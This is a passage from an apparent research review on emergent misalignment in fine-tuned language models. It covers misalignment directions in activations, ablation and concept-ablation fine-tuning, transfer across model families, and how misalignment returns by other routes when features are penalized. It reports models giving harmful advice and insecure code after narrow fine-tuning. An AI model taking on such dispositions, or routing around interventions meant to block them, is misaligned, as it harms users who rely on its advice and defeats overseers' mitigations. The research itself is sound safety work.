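| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data therefore mattered at least as much as its topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in behavior. Misalignment spread more readily to new topics within the same task, such as giving advice, than to new tasks, such as summarizing.

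Ablation did not always transfer either. When Li and colleagues erased the medical Olmo model's own direction from its activations, misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead erased the direction found in the insecure-code model, misaligned answers rose to 15.3%. An effect this large may seem surprising, since the two directions were nearly orthogonal. Perhaps the medical model's activations normally have a large component along the insecure-code direction, so that erasing it shifted them substantially, as it did with the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B.

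A high cosine can overstate how much two models share. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a difference in means is often large along those directions, whatever the difference represents. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations to even out this variation before comparing directions. The cosine between the financial and sports directions then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine between directions from different datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice, while separate training runs on the same code gave 0.75–0.84. Erasing the code direction did not reduce misalignment in the medical model, although erasing the medical model's own direction in the most effective layers reduced it from 21% to 10%.

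There is even less evidence of a direction shared between model families. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, then counted how many of 115 replies to non-coding prompts contained code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. Syed also used linear maps to translate directions between families. Six of the twelve translated directions reduced the count by 13 to 46, but random or orthogonal vectors of the same length had comparable effects. Because the test counted code and not harmful answers, even the directions that worked within one model might represent only a tendency to write code.

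### Erasing a direction during training

Erasing a direction from a finished model tests whether the model uses it. To test whether a model needs the direction in order to *learn* a disposition, researchers can erase it throughout fine-tuning, then test the model without the erasure. If the layers after the erasure receive h − (r·h)r, changing r·h at that point has no effect on the training loss:

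∂(loss)/∂(r·h) = 0

Training therefore has no incentive to increase r·h there. If the disposition still appears, the model can learn it another way.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning. They compared a misaligned model with the original to find candidate directions, using principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders. They then interpreted the candidates, chose which ones to erase, and fine-tuned with those directions erased. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small. Nadaf adds that the reduction varied severalfold with the method of finding directions. Erasing the leading principal components without interpreting them also prevented misalignment, but the model no longer learned the intended task.

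Drake and Eberstadt tested the same idea with a single misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on insecure code normally produced misaligned answers 4.75% of the time. Erasing the direction during training reduced this to 1.6%, while erasing a random one left it at 4.4%. With the misalignment direction erased, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was still insecure, compared with 10.4% in the random control. So most of the broader misalignment required the direction, though the model could learn to write insecure code without it. But the experiment had only one training run per condition.

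Nadaf's version had a larger but less selective effect. Erasing the reckless-speaker subspace during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while erasing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. However, the model no longer gave bad advice in its training domain either. The erasure may have removed its ability to represent a reckless speaker. Because the model didn't learn the narrow behavior, we can't tell from this result whether the broad one needs a separate direction. Erasing the random subspace also probably removed much less of the activation.

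Erasing the same subspace only after training removed just 36% of the misalignment. The trained model may have developed other routes to the misaligned behavior, or the intervention may have been less effective at that stage. Either way, if erasing the subspace during training prevents a disposition from forming, that does not show that the finished disposition depends entirely on the subspace.

### Misalignment that returns by another route

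Pushing activations away from a misalignment direction during training can make the model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. With random pushes of the same size, the rate was 15–19%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. Let r·h be the component of the activation h along the direction r. If fitting the data requires r·h to be 3 and the researcher subtracts 4 during training, the weights must learn to produce 7, and r·h stays at 7 when the subtraction stops. Erasing the component during training avoids this, because no value of r·h that the weights produce can improve the fit.

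Penalizing chosen features during fine-tuning can work at first and then fail. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reduce misalignment, then penalized the model during fine-tuning whenever these features moved in the misaligned direction. At one penalty strength, this reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six training domains, with only a small loss in the narrow behavior. The features came from a model trained on financial advice, so at least part of the mechanism was shared with the other domains.

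When training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the 20th, so its return didn't require later layers to learn to bypass layer 20. They then replaced the layer 20 activations of a model whose misalignment had returned with the original model's as it generated each token. The misaligned answers disappeared, so the signal must still have passed through layer 20, or at least depended on it.

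A new search at the same layer found other features that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment. Penalizing these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during extended training. The original 20 had been enough to control the behavior and to block most of it early in training, but other directions in the same layer could replace them.
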